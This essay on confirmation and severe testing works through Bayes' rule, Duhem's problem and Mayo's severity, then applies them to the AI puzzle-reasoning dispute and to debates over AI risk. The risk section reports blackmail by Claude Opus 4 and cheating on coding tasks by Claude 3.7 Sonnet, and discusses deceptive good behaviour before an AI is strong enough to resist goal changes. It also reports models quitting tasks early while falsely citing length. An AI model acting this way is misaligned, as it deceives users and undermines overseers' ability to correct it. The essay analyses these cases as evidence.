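# When a Passed Test Confirms a Hypothesis: Severity and Predictive Validity

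## What does it mean for a test to confirm a hypothesis?

Evidence confirms a hypothesis when it supports the hypothesis without proving it. Philosophers and statisticians study when an observation supports a claim, and by how much. Doctors face this question when they read a lab result, physicists when an experiment comes out as their theory predicted, and engineers when an AI system scores well on an exam. Each case involves a *hypothesis*, a claim that may be true or false, and a *test*, a procedure for checking it. The *outcome* is the test's result. People say that a hypothesis has passed a test when the outcome agrees with it.

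Many rival hypotheses usually fit everything anyone has observed, so the observations cannot single out one of them with certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) traces this difficulty to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. A passed test may therefore be strong evidence for a hypothesis, weak evidence or none at all. To tell which, one needs to know how probable the pass was if the hypothesis is true and how probable it was if the hypothesis is false.

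### Two senses of "confirm"

In *Confirmation*, the philosophers Hájek and Joyce distinguish two senses of the word. Evidence confirms a hypothesis in the absolute sense if it leaves the hypothesis highly probable, and in the incremental sense if it raises the hypothesis's probability. Their example is a positive test for AIDS, which raises the probability that a person has the disease, though a false alarm may still be more likely.

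An example with invented numbers shows how much the two senses can differ. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a disease, and that a test comes back positive for 99% of the people who have it and 2% of those who don't. Among 100,000 people, 99 of the 100 who are ill will test positive, and so will 1,998 of the 99,900 who are healthy. A positive result therefore raises the probability of illness from 0.1% to about 4.7%, which is a very large increase, but the person is still probably healthy.

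The incremental sense of confirmation is the useful one for judging a test. In this sense, an outcome confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability, even slightly. An outcome that lowers the probability disconfirms the hypothesis, and one that does not change it is irrelevant.

This definition also rules out treating opposite results as confirmation of the same hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this error with a case from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. A child says that their father has abused them, and a forensic psychiatrist declares that this confirms the father's guilt. But if the child had reported no abuse, the psychiatrist might have declared that this confirmed guilt too, on the theory that violence had prompted the denial. Both verdicts can be correct in the absolute sense, since guilt might be probable either way, but they can't both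 be correct in the incremental sense. If a report of abuse raises the probability of guilt, the lack of a report has to lower it.

### Likelihoods and Bayes' rule

The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed outcome if that hypothesis is true. Calculating it usually requires further assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the example of a blood test, which is evidence about a diagnosis only if we assume something about how each disorder affects the blood.

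A hypothesis's likelihood is different from its probability, although everyday English treats the two words as synonyms. Deborah Mayo (2025) notes in *Severe Testing* that any hypothesis that fits the data perfectly has a likelihood of one. Many rival hypotheses can therefore have a likelihood of one at the same time, but they cannot all have a probability of one.

A likelihood means little without another to compare it with. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the outcome if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false (or if some named rival is true). A ratio above one favours the hypothesis, and a ratio below one counts against it. Finding nothing can also be evidence. In *Absence of Evidence*, Downey supposes that explorers would by now have had a 99% chance of finding unicorns if there were any. The probability of having found none is then 1%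 if unicorns exist and 100% if they don't, which gives a ratio of 100 to 1 against unicorns.

Bayes' rule turns the likelihood ratio into a change of probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. Write H for the hypothesis, E for the outcome, and P(E | H) for the probability of E if H is true. Then:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

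Arbital's *Bayes' rule* states that "the prior odds times the likelihood ratio yield the posterior odds." *Prior* means before the outcome is known, and *posterior* means after. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, which gives P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), and the same formula with not-H in place of H. Dividing the first formula by the second cancels P(E), which is convenient because the overall probability of an outcome is often the hardest number to estimate.

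### A worked example

A seed merchant has 1,000 unlabeled sacks of wheat. Of these, 300 hold a drought-resistant variety and 700 hold an ordinary variety that looks the same. The merchant picks a sack at random. The hypothesis is that this sack holds the resistant variety, and its prior probability is 0.3.

To test it, the merchant sows a tray of seed, lets it sprout, withholds water for three days and checks whether the seedlings are still alive. Resistant seedlings survive this with probability 0.95, and ordinary ones with probability 0.90. The seedlings survive. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The prior odds were 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so the posterior odds are about 0.45, which is a probability of 0.31. Counting sacks gives the same answer. If the merchant ran the test on all 1,000, then 285 resistant sacks and 630 ordinary ones would pass, and 285 is 31% of 915. Although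 the outcome had a probability of 0.95 under the hypothesis, observing it raised the probability of the hypothesis only from 0.30 to 0.31.

Now suppose the merchant withholds water for three weeks, and resistant seedlings still survive with probability 0.95 but ordinary ones with probability only 0.10. The likelihood ratio of a pass rises to 9.5, and the posterior probability to about 0.80. A pass is as probable under the hypothesis as before, so the improvement comes entirely from the lower survival rate of ordinary seedlings.

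The table adds two more versions of the test.

| Treatment of the tray | P(pass) if resistant | P(pass) if ordinary | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three days without water | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Three weeks without water | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Water every day | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | (no tray fails) |
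| Six weeks without water | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.84 | 0.15 |

Failing a test can be fair evidence against a hypothesis even when passing it would give almost no support. In the three-day test, ordinary wheat is twice as likely to fail (0.10) as resistant wheat (0.05), but both usually pass, so a pass does little to show that the wheat is resistant.

### Implying the outcome is neither enough nor required

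Hypothetico-deductivism develops the intuitive idea that a hypothesis gains support when something it implies happens. In its basic version, an outcome confirms a hypothesis if the hypothesis and background assumptions together logically entail the outcome, and the background assumptions alone do not.

The last two rows of the table show that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a pass to raise the hypothesis's probability. With water every day, resistant seedlings are certain to survive, so the hypothesis implies a pass. But ordinary seedlings are also certain to survive, so the probability stays at 0.3. With six weeks of drought, the hypothesis does not imply a pass, since four in ten resistant trays die. A pass still raises the probability to 0.84, higher than the three-week test could, because ordinary trays hardly ever survive.

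The hypothetico-deductive idea is partly right, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a theorem that makes it precise. If a hypothesis entails an outcome, and its probability did not start at zero or one, the outcome raises that probability, and so confirms the hypothesis, unless the outcome was already certain. The increase is larger the less expected the outcome was. But if daily watering kept 99% of ordinary trays alive instead of all of them, a pass would raise the merchant's probability for the hypothesis only from 0.300 to 0.302, which counts as confirmation by the definition but is too small a change to act on.

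The basic hypothetico-deductive account has a more serious problem, which is that it fails to count some good evidence as confirming. It requires a hypothesis to entail the evidence that confirms it, but Hájek and Joyce point out that statistical hypotheses have no strict observable consequences. Any sequence of heads and tails, for example, is logically compatible with a fair coin. Under this requirement, evidence could not confirm most hypotheses in medicine and social science. The account also treats the sighting of a black swan as neutral toward the hypothesis that black swans exist, even though the sighting proves it, because the hypothesis does not entail that this particular bird is a black swan.

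### Outcomes that cannot decide between two hypotheses

The watered tray is an example of a general rule that data cannot discriminate between two hypotheses that predict them equally well. Wagenmakers, Lee and colleagues (2020) trace this rule to the early twentieth century in *The Principle of Predictive Irrelevance*.

They illustrate it with two weather forecasters. On the first day both issue the same forecast, so the weather cannot show which of them is better. On the second day their forecasts differ. For example, one gives a 10% chance of sun and the other 20%, so sun would favour the second forecaster by two to one. But both give a 40% chance of partly cloudy skies, and the day turns out partly cloudy, so the result doesn't favour either of them. On the third day it rains, which both had given a 5% chance. The rain is surprising, but it isn't evidence of who forecasts better, because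 both thought it equally unlikely.

Whether a result is irrelevant depends on which two hypotheses are being compared. Suppose that a magician's coin is either fair or a trick coin, and that a trick coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The first toss lands tails. The probability of tails was 1/2 for a fair coin and also for a trick coin of unknown type, so the toss doesn't change the odds that the coin is fair. But it does show that if the coin is a trick coin, it has two tails. The second toss will therefore bear on fairness, because another tail would favour the trick coin by two to one and a head would rule it out.

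A less obvious mistake is to treat evidence about the direction of an effect as evidence that the effect exists. Wagenmakers and colleagues imagine a trial that gives two drugs to patients in pairs and records which patient improves more. One hypothesis is that the drugs are equivalent, so each wins half the time. The other allows the first drug's winning rate to be anything from 0 to 1, without favoring either drug. The likelihood of this second hypothesis is an average over all the rates it allows, and a likelihood ratio built from such averages is called a *Bayes factor*. Suppose the first drug wins in the first pair. Under both hypotheses, the probability of this was 1/2, so the Bayes factor is exactly one. Yet a researcher who assumes that the drugs differ, and starts from one standard prior, will now put 82% of the probability on the first drug being better. That is a reasonable answer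 to which drug is better if they differ, but it isn't evidence that they do.

A larger sample does not always prevent this mistake. Wagenmakers and colleagues show that, with 42 measurements, a result can be just improbable enough under "no effect" for a conventional significance test to reject that hypothesis, even though a rival that allows a broad range of effects predicted the result no better. The choice of rival matters a good deal. A hypothesis that named exactly the average effect in those 42 measurements would have a likelihood almost seven times that of "no effect", but someone would have had to propose it without seeing the data.

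### Well tested and probably true

A large likelihood ratio against one rival can also make a hypothesis look better tested than it is. Mayo discusses the claim that 90% of swans are white, set against the claim that all swans are black. One white swan refutes the all-black claim, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the 90% claim is infinite. The ratio would still be infinite if only three swans in a sample of ten were white, even though that result is about 30,000 times more probable if 30% of swans are white than if 90% are. Mayo concludes that the better supported of two hypotheses can be very poorly tested.

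She distinguishes "well tested" from "probable", and the merchant's sacks show that a hypothesis can be either one without the other. Suppose that 98 of every 100 sacks were resistant and the merchant watered the tray every day. After the pass, the hypothesis has a probability of 0.98, but nobody has tested it. Now suppose that only one sack in 1,000 were resistant and the tray survived six weeks of drought. An ordinary sack had a 95% chance of failing, so the hypothesis has passed a hard test. Its probability is still only about 1.2%, because 4,995 ordinary sacks pass for every 60 resistant ones.

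Bayesians and Mayo disagree about which of these things a passed test establishes. A Bayesian wants the posterior probability, and the rarity of resistant sacks is part of the evidence that a sensible merchant would use. Mayo wants to measure how well a test has probed a claim. She calls this severity, and it is roughly the probability that the result would have been less favourable if the claim were false. She generally assigns no prior probability to a statistical hypothesis, because she treats the quantity it describes as fixed. The sacks suit the Bayesian unusually well, because the merchant can find the prior by counting them. Nobody can do that for a new theory of gravity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges in its account of the Bayesian approach that prior probabilities are often vague or indeterminate. In such a case, two scientists may agree on every likelihood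 and still disagree about whether the theory is probably true.

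## Does the hypothesis imply the outcome?

Scientists can disagree about likelihoods as well as priors, because a hypothesis rarely implies an outcome by itself. Even the wheat merchant relied on further assumptions. Resistant seedlings survive a drought only if nothing else kills them, so if the seedlings die, the wheat may not be resistant, or someone may have left a heater on overnight.

### The derivation chain

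Write H for the hypothesis and O for the outcome. Let A stand for the *auxiliary assumptions*, the other claims that one needs in order to derive the outcome (for example, that an instrument works), and let C stand for the conditions of the test. A prediction then has the form:

(H and A and C) → O

The psychologist Paul Meehl discussed this formula in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978). If O does not happen, at least one of H, A and C is false, but we cannot tell which from logic alone.

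The French physicist Pierre Duhem had made the same argument about physics in 1906, and philosophers still call it Duhem's problem. He thought a physicist was more like a doctor, who has to work out what is wrong from the symptoms of the whole body, than a watchmaker, who can take a broken watch apart and examine each wheel.

In Meehl's example, a researcher suspects that social fear affects how people see. The researcher recruits teenage boys who score high on a questionnaire for social introversion, and tries to frighten them by having an attractive assistant act flirtatious but hostile towards them. Their vision turns out normal. The theory may be wrong. Or an auxiliary assumption may be wrong, because the questionnaire doesn't measure introversion or assistants like this one don't frighten introverted boys. Or the assistant may have forgotten her instructions, so that the conditions of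 the test did not hold.

How much the failure should count against the theory depends on how much one trusted the auxiliaries and conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the theory starts with a probability of 0.60. The effect always appears if the theory, auxiliaries and conditions all hold, and otherwise appears one time in ten for unrelated reasons. The table compares a researcher who has good grounds to trust the auxiliaries and conditions with one who does not.

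| Probability that A and C hold | Theory after a failure | A and C after a failure | Theory after a pass | A and C after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

With trustworthy auxiliaries, a failure nearly refutes the theory. With doubtful ones, the theory's probability falls only from 0.60 to 0.43, and the failure also counts heavily against the auxiliaries. A pass is strong evidence for the theory in both rows, and it also supports the auxiliaries, because the effect would have been unlikely if the theory or any auxiliary were false. The strength of this evidence depends on the one-in-ten figure. If the effect turned up half the time for unrelated reasons, a pass would raise the theory's probability only to 0.74 in the first row.

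Meehl thought that this problem is worse for psychologists than for physicists, because psychologists find it harder to test their auxiliaries separately and their auxiliaries usually have nothing to do with the theory being tested. A physicist who uses a cyclotron to study nuclear particles relies on a theory of the cyclotron that is mostly about such particles, whereas a theory of fear and vision does not help to show that a questionnaire works. Meehl (2003) later divided the auxiliaries into theories borrowed from elsewhere, assumptions about instruments, and a clause that all else is equal. Meehl (1990) listed ten factors that obscure tests of weak theories. Some, such as poor auxiliaries and small samples, make good theories look bad, while others, such as journals' preference for positive results, make bad theories look good. A reader who only counts the passes and failures in a research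 literature may therefore learn very little.

Blaming an auxiliary is sometimes right. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory implied. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, gave up the assumption that there were no more planets, and calculated where a new one had to be. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, and Le Verrier then tried to explain it the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but nobody could find it. This time the fault was in Newton's theory, and Einstein's general relativity accounted for the discrepancy in 1915.

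Le Verrier's reasoning was equally sensible in both cases. Newton's theory had a long record of precise successes, and *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a set of reading notes on another of Meehl's papers, reports that Meehl thought a theory should be rescued only if it had such a record. The repair should also leave the core of the theory unchanged and follow from it. Both of Le Verrier's repairs met these conditions. Astronomers also knew from each repair where to look, and by looking they found that one was wrong.

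### Specific and vague predictions

A hypothesis can imply an outcome and still gain little support from it, if the hypothesis would have been compatible with almost any other outcome. Meehl imagines using a theory of climate to predict that it will rain some time next April. Nobody will be impressed when it does. If he predicts rain on 7 of the 30 days and gets exactly 7, people may put it down to luck. If he names the 7 days and is right, they will start to take the theory seriously, and more so if he also gets the number of inches of rain roughly right.

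These predictions differ in how many outcomes they allow. If each day is either wet or dry, a 30-day month has 2³⁰ possible patterns, or a little over a billion. "Rain some time in April" fits all but one of them, the completely dry month. "Rain on seven days" fits 2,035,800 patterns. "Rain on three days" fits 30 × 29 × 28 / 6, or 4,060, and "rain on these three days" fits exactly one.

Suppose one forecaster predicts three wet days in a 30-day month, with every choice of days equally likely, while another names the 3rd, the 11th and the 20th. If it rains on just those days, the likelihood ratio is 4,060 to 1 in favour of the second forecaster. If it rains on any other three days, only the second forecaster is refuted. Real rain comes in spells, so naming three days in a row is less risky than the count suggests. Meehl notes that Bayesians and followers of the philosopher Karl Popper agree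 about such cases. Popper valued theories for surviving attempts to refute them, and Bayesians want the outcome to have been improbable beforehand.

Many theories in psychology predict only a direction, for example that one group will score higher than another. Meehl (1967) pointed out that improving an experiment often makes it easier for such a theory to pass. Two groups almost never have exactly the same average, so a large enough sample will reveal some difference, and a worthless theory has about an even chance of having predicted its direction. In physics, improving an experiment makes the test harder, because the theory predicts a number and better measurement narrows the range of results that agree with it.

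A hypothesis is at its vaguest when it has enough free parameters to fit any data. A *free parameter* is a number that the hypothesis leaves open and the researcher sets from the data. A straight line has two, its slope and its height, so one can draw a line through any two points. Similarly, a polynomial with 30 coefficients can pass exactly through any 30 daily temperatures, even made-up ones. The perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the formula describes the weather, but predicting the temperature on the 31st day would test it.

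The number of parameters is only a rough guide to this flexibility. A wave with one free parameter, its frequency, can match any pattern of pluses and minuses at any number of suitably placed points. The set of outcomes that the hypothesis excludes is a better guide. A Bayes factor accounts for flexibility automatically, because a hypothesis that spreads its probability over many outcomes can assign only a little to each.

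Auxiliary assumptions can act as free parameters too. Meehl conjectured that a single dominant gene produces a personality type, schizotypy, from which schizophrenia sometimes develops. If so, about half of the parents of people with schizophrenia should carry the gene. Suppose that a psychological test is positive for 80% of carriers and 10% of other people. Then the conjecture implies that 45% of the parents will test positive, which is a risky prediction. But Meehl expected that a researcher who found some other figure would not abandon the theory, and would announce instead that the theory, the psychological test or the diagnoses must be wrong. A researcher who can choose among these afterwards is nearly as free as one with 30 coefficients. The remedy is to say in advance which result would count against the theory, and to check the auxiliaries separately. (Whether a hypothesis that someone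 fitted to the data afterwards can gain any support from them is a further question.)

### Why did AI models fail large puzzles?

A 2025 dispute about AI centered on this problem. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave puzzles to reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long stretch of working before they answer. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In another, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The researchers could make the puzzles harder one step at a time and have a program check every move.

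Every model's accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although most of their token allowance was unused. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop reasoning that generalises.

A model that can reason in a general way will solve the larger puzzle only if three auxiliary assumptions hold: the puzzle has a solution, the answer fits into the space allowed, and the model tries to write it out in full. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) challenges all three. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, and Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing when they didn't solve it. For the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen estimated that each move takes ten tokens, the word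 fragments that models read and write. A 13-disk answer would then need about 82,000 tokens, and the experiment allowed 64,000. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. In a small number of trials, Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and several models got it right.

These objections account for only some of the failures. An 8-disk answer has 255 moves and needs about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before the limits. In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks and River Crossing with six or more pairs, and the models still collapsed. With 8 disks, they typically made their first wrong move around move 40, and in River Crossing they mostly failed from three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves. The successful programs are also weaker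 evidence than they look, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model might reproduce the program from memory even if it could not reason.

A better test is to change one auxiliary assumption at a time. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. The model still failed at around 8 disks, so answer length cannot fully explain the failure. On solvable versions of River Crossing, however, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that held four, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three. The original failures with large numbers of pairs therefore occurred because the puzzles were impossible.

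The assumption that the models try matters more than either side could have known in 2025. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) sorted failures on the Tower of Hanoi into wrong attempts and cases where the model stopped and said the task was too long for it, though the whole answer would have fitted. The second kind made up 73% of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% for DeepSeek R1, both of which Shojaee and colleagues had tested, but 11% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that stops early might have failed anyway, but at least part of the problem was not a lack of ability, because further training on worked solutions without such remarks more than halved early stopping and raised accuracy more than training on all correct solutions did.

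Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, proposed that a model which carries out an algorithm should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, and that a sudden collapse points to pattern matching. Their own formula undermines this. If each move is right with probability p, a solution of L moves is right with probability of about p to the power L. Someone who understood the puzzle perfectly but slipped on one move in a hundred would complete 5 disks 73% of the time, 8 disks 8% of the time and 10 disks about once in 30,000 attempts, so a sudden collapse can happen without pattern matching.

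That formula is too simple, because it treats errors as independent. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that it fits real models badly. They derived a two-parameter formula, which assumes that small errors in how a model attends to earlier text build up until they cross a threshold. Across eight repetitive tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts, the new formula mostly fitted well, though it failed completely in one case. Its curve also stays near 100% and then drops. The good fit does not prove that their mechanism is right, but more than one account predicts a sharp drop, so observing one cannot decide between them.

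Newer models do better, though they can still fail on large puzzles. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini solved 73% of a set of Tower of Hanoi problems without help. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used a puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap places. The models from 2025 had failed it with four checkers a side, or 24 moves. GPT-5.2 completed it with 16 a side, or 288 moves, in every run when it was given the strategy and a procedure that looks ahead and takes votes when its answers disagree. Without that procedure, it got a few particular steps wrong more than half the time. Utsho and colleagues, whose tests included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, still found sharp declines on nine kinds of puzzle.

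The evidence suggests that the models of early 2025 often knew the method but could not reliably carry out hundreds of steps, and that some stopped before they had to. This fits the original finding that supplying the method made no difference. The limitation is real, and Shojaee and colleagues were right that the output limit did not cause most of it. But failing to execute a long procedure without error is poor evidence that a model cannot reason, since most people who can reason would also fail.

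### What did early arguments about AI risk predict?

In the puzzle dispute, people could restate the hypothesis and test it again within weeks. It is harder to say what an argument from 2007 or 2014 implied about systems that did not yet exist. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 had weakened one early argument for AI risk. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, had written for years about how hard it would be to specify human values in a form a machine could use. GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people, and anyone could ask for its judgement. Barnett claimed that a problem MIRI's researchers had thought hard had turned out to be fairly easy, and that they should therefore be less worried. He did not claim they had predicted that a superintelligence would misunderstand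 people.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the arguments had never depended on AI being bad at language. One text in dispute was Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, about a device that makes a chosen outcome happen. Its owner wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and the building explodes and throws her out. Bensinger granted that this device cannot understand speech, but thought this didn't matter to the argument, because a device that could hold a conversation would still need the right goals. Yudkowsky added that, if anyone had asked, MIRI would have said that a superintelligence would be very good at predicting what humans write. Bensinger did concede that neither of them had expected AI to become so good with language before it matched humans at science in general.

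What people say in 2023 about their earlier views is weak evidence of what those views were, but here we have texts from before language models. Bensinger's 2013 essay was titled *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI told to make people happy might do something horrible while fully understanding that its programmers had not meant this. MIRI's first technical research agenda, from the same year, also made clear that the difficulty was not poor understanding of language. So Bensinger is right on the main point. These authors expected advanced AI to understand human values, and a model's good answers to moral questions are not evidence against the claim that it might not act on those values. Good answers are hardly evidence for the claim either, since people who expected AI to be safe also predicted them.

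Another claim in the same literature did make a risky prediction. Bostrom argued that researchers could not put off giving an AI the right values until it was clever enough to grasp their intentions easily, because by then it would resist any change to its goals. Events have not followed that order so far, since language models grasp what people mean and developers still retrain them all the time. One can reply that Bostrom had in mind a system that pursues long-term goals of its own, which the chatbots of 2023 did not do. This is a fair reading of the book, but it rescues the claim by adding an auxiliary assumption, and it leaves a period in which developers can use a model's grasp of values to train it. Barnett's argument is strongest here. It gives some reason to think the problem is easier than Bostrom described, but it does not challenge the claim that understanding values is different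 from caring about them.

Two years later Barnett made a broader charge with two colleagues at the company Mechanize. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI. The book argues that training with current methods gives an AI preferences that nobody can predict and that almost certainly differ from ours, and that an AI more powerful than humanity would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues grant that demanding a hostile superintelligence as evidence would be unreasonable. They ask instead for predictions about earlier systems, and find none. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares have explained every new development after the fact and called it compatible with the theory.

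The book's central claim is falsifiable in principle. It would be false if someone built a superintelligence with current methods and people went on living beside it for a century. That test would come too late to be useful, so a useful test has to rely on what the theory implies about weaker systems.

Barnett and colleagues argue that if the theory were true, people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. But the theory does not imply that they would. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the time before an AI is strong enough to win from the time after. Bostrom had already written in 2014 that a weak AI with bad goals would have reason to behave well until it was strong, so the idea was not invented to explain friendly chatbots. Friendly behaviour is therefore about equally probable whether the theory is true or false, and is little evidence for either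 side. Barnett and colleagues object that one could say the same of a coworker who brings cookies to the office and might be planning to poison everyone. The comparison is less helpful than it seems, because we dismiss the poisoning theory based on long experience with coworkers, and nobody has such experience with superintelligent AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares are on weaker ground when they do cite evidence. They list cases such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks and Grok praising Hitler, and they say that these look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all very human. A model that had learned from human writing to imitate people would sometimes do such things, so the list does not favour alien drives over human ones. (One reader replied to Barnett and colleagues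 that it hardly matters, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too.)

The list also means that Yudkowsky and Soares cannot count bad behaviour as support and good behaviour as neutral, just as the psychiatrist could not take both an accusation and its absence as proof of guilt. Suppose a serious incident in a given year has a probability of 30% if their theory is true and 10% if it is false. An incident then favours the theory by three to one, and a year without one counts against it by nine to seven. The second effect is much smaller, but it adds up over years without an incident.

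Another reader defended the book by saying that some arguments are logical, not empirical. The predicted behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and when researchers do produce it in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as contrived. That last complaint is fair, and a critic who asks for evidence from current systems should say beforehand what would count. But a valid argument makes its conclusion only as credible as its premises, and one premise here is about training methods in use now. Yudkowsky and Soares support it by analogy with evolution, which produced humans who like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can adjust only the genome, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly, so they expect developers to get roughly what they train for. The two sides therefore disagree about how well a model's behaviour in unfamiliar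 situations matches what its developers intended, and people can observe this before superintelligence exists.

Neither side has put numbers on that disagreement. In the discussion of the essay, one participant offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines or their supposed implications. A bet on extinction would be pointless because nobody could collect if it happened, but the two sides could bet on how often next year's models will deceive their users in situations that neither side has chosen.

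## Could the test have failed the hypothesis?

A hypothesis can correctly predict the outcome of a test that could not have shown it to be false. For example, a merchant testing whether wheat is drought-resistant will never discover that a sack holds ordinary wheat if he waters every tray of seedlings. Karl Popper built a philosophy of science around this problem in the 1930s, and since the 1980s Deborah Mayo has been developing his idea into something people can calculate.

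### Popper on corroboration

In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1934) argued that scientists start with a guess, deduce what it rules out, and then look for it. He rejected the view that they collect observations and generalise from them, because he thought observations serve only to test a hypothesis someone has already proposed. He called a hypothesis *corroborated* if it had survived serious attempts to refute it.

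When Popper said that a theory was corroborated by passing a severe test, he did not mean that it was probable. The more a theory covers, the more ways it can be wrong, so a law about all bodies everywhere is less probable than a summary of last year's measurements, though scientists still want the law. Popper even held that universal theories have zero probability.

Popper worked out formulas for the degree of corroboration, but Mayo notes that he regarded them only as potential measures. Such a formula compares a statement of the hypothesis with a statement of the evidence. Suppose the evidence is that a theory correctly predicted how 50 patients would respond to a drug. A researcher who tested 50 patients can truthfully report this, and so can one who tested 100 and left out the 50 failures. The formula gives both the same score. Popper warned that people would deceive themselves if they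 took the score for a degree of corroboration when the evidence had not come from sincere attempts to overthrow the hypothesis. He did not think anyone could fully reduce this condition to a formula.

A sincere researcher can run a useless test, so sincerity matters less than whether the test would probably have exposed the hypothesis if it were false. Mayo points out in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* that Popper could not comfortably say that any test would do this. Saying so amounts to calling the test reliable, and people learn which tests are reliable by generalising from experience, which Popper had said science could do without. He ended up treating corroboration as a report on a theory's past successes, with little bearing on its future.

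### Mayo's two requirements

Mayo keeps Popper's emphasis on attempted refutation and drops his ban on induction. For data to support a hypothesis, she requires that:

1. the hypothesis agrees with the data, and
2. with high probability, the hypothesis would not have passed the test so well if it were false.

Severity, the probability in the second requirement, is a property of the testing procedure. It is how often the results would fit the hypothesis less well than the actual results did, if the hypothesis were false and the whole procedure were repeated many times. Severity therefore depends on results that nobody observed, which many Bayesians consider irrelevant once the data are in.

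According to the weaker of Mayo's two principles, agreement is no evidence for a claim if the method was practically guaranteed to produce it whether or not the claim was true. Her example is a set of clinical trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010, for which over 100 cancer patients signed up. A statistical model was supposed to predict which chemotherapy would work for each patient, and it had done well when its developers tested it on samples they had apparently held back. But a student warned that they had removed more than half of the original samples and kept the ones that fitted best. When researchers at another cancer centre properly separated the samples for building the model from those for testing it, its predictions were no better than chance. The developers' test could hardly have gone badly, so the good result was no evidence that the model worked.

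The strong principle adds that a claim gains support when it passes a test that was highly capable of finding flaws in it. Mayo illustrates this by weighing herself on three scales before and after a trip to Britain. When she returns, all three show a gain of at least four pounds. She also picks up three copies of her one-pound book, and every scale registers the extra three pounds, just as before the trip. Any single scale might have drifted, but it would be a preposterous coincidence if all three had drifted together and still weighed the books correctly. Her conclusion that she gained weight is therefore more secure than any one of the readings.

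Popper more or less accepted only the weak principle. The scales example makes this seem too cautious, because the readings of three scales that are rarely wrong in the long run are also evidence of Mayo's weight today. The example involves no formal statistics, and we can ask the same questions about almost any claim, including the claim that a neural network is a good model of the human mind.

Severe tests can help with Duhem's problem too. Biologists used to think that every infectious agent contained DNA or RNA. Stanley Prusiner studied kuru (a fatal brain disease in New Guinea) and related diseases, and found an agent that seemed to consist of protein alone. At first he assumed that he had made a mistake. But the agent survived ultraviolet light, boiling and hospital disinfectants, which destroy viruses and bacteria. At least one of these treatments should have worked if the agent had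 contained DNA or RNA. Substances that destroy proteins did disable it. Prusiner needed only tests that would probably have revealed the particular mistake he was worried about, so he did not have to verify every assumption behind his experiments.

### P-values and power

By the 1930s statisticians had most of the tools needed to measure severity. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher offered Muriel Bristol a cup of tea, which she refused because he had put the milk in first. She claimed she could taste the difference. Mayo imagines testing her on 16 cups, each randomly chosen to have either the milk or the tea poured first. The *null hypothesis* is that she is guessing and has an even chance of being right about each cup.

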